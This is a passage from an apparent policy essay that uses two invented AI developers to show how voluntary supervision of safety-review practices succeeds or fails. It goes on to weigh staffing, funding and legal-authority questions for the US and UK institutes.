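Suppose two invented developers, Alder and Birch, sign the same agreement in January. Both have a rule that the safety team gets 15 working days to review a model before release. In February, a researcher at Alder tells the examiners that her team stops work on the launch date, whether or not it has finished.

The examiners cannot rely on one person's account, and a report that repeated her words would identify her. They interview all nine members of the team so that she does not stand out. They then compare the testing logs with the launch dates of the past six models and find that four reviews lasted seven days or fewer. The board papers described each of those four reviews as "complete". In a survey, 80% of product managers say the safety team could postpone a launch, but only 30% of the safety team agree.

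At the end of April, the examiners send every director a finding that product managers repeatedly cut reviews short and that the board did not know. The examiners do not claim that any released model was dangerous, because they have no evidence of that.

Alder replies within the 30 days. It first proposes training product managers on the importance of safety, but the examiners reject this because the same people would still control the schedule. Alder then agrees that only an executive outside the product department may shorten a review, and must send the board a written reason for doing so.

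In September the examiners check the next two launches. Both reviews took 15 days, but the team says that one began before the model was finished, and that five of its days went to a version the company never released. The dates alone would not have shown this. Alder changes the rule so that the 15 days begin when the final version arrives. The examiners close the finding in December, after a third launch, and plan to ask about it again the following year.

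The remedy costs Alder perhaps $2 million in delays. That is less than the $3 million it had to spare in the formula, so Alder stays in the agreement without any extra pressure. Supervision by agreement could work well in cases like this, where a legal order to "complete all reviews" might have produced the 15 days only on paper.

### The same finding at a firm that refuses

Birch's examiners collect the same evidence, but Birch plans to launch a major model in June and expects a rival to launch in July. Birch would lose its lead if it waited for a full review. Its head of products says the length of a review is a business decision, and its lawyers argue that the examiners have gone beyond the agreement.

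Birch does not answer by the deadline at the end of May, so the institute publishes its short notice of non-response. Two large customers ask questions, and Birch tells them it has a technical disagreement with the institute. Birch launches in June after a four-day review. The examiners know this, but the agreement gives them no say over the launch.

The board gives notice in July, which ends the supervision by October. The agreement requires Birch to cooperate for the 90-day notice period, but on legal advice it cancels the remaining interviews and sends no more papers. The institute could sue under a binding contract, but the case would probably last longer than the notice period. If the institute won, it might receive only one set of minutes about a model already on sale.

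The employee who first described the short reviews is now in a worse position than her counterpart at Alder. Birch's managers have guessed who she is, and her post has been cut in a reorganisation. The promise not to retaliate may have ended with the agreement, unless the contract said it would continue. Her best hope is a whistleblower law that covers what she said.

Under a statute, a regulator could have demanded the missing papers in May, required Birch to separate the review from the product department, and fined it for refusing. It is harder to say whether the regulator should also have had the power to stop the June launch, since nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. Legislation would not have made Birch's managers more sincere about the reviews, but it would have prevented them from ending the examination by writing a letter.

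A higher *p* might have kept Birch in the agreement, but Birch could still have stayed on Alder's first terms, with a training course and an unchanged calendar. The examiners would then have had to decide whether to reject that remedy and risk another threat to leave.

### Who would do the work

DNB's team completed roughly one assessment a year for each expert, and the SEC's three monitors for each bank were too few. Five examiners for each of the five developers that have agreements with the US centre would therefore be a modest number. Assuming each examiner costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, all 25 would cost $7.5 million a year. The centre's whole allocation is $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press, so to do this work it would need more money or have to run far fewer model tests. The UK institute could probably afford such a team after its recent funding increase.

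Either body would also have to recruit people who have worked in senior management. INPO's members lend it such people, but AI developers compete too closely to do the same. Former employees could be used instead, if they do no work on companies in which they still hold shares.

A government body generally doesn't need a special power to talk to someone who has agreed to it. The UK institute could probably sign such an agreement as part of the government's ordinary business. The US centre can cite NIST's long practice of making research agreements with companies. A study of how developers decide on releases would fit that practice fairly well. An examination that ends in a finding against a named company looks less like research, and a cautious government lawyer might want Congress to authorise it.

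The Paperwork Reduction Act would complicate the staff survey. It generally requires an American agency to get approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more people outside the government the same questions, even if answering is voluntary. Hiring a contractor would not avoid this, because the law also covers surveys that an agency sponsors. Approval involves public notices and can take months. It would also give the White House a say in what the centre asks a developer's employees, and several developers deal directly with the president.
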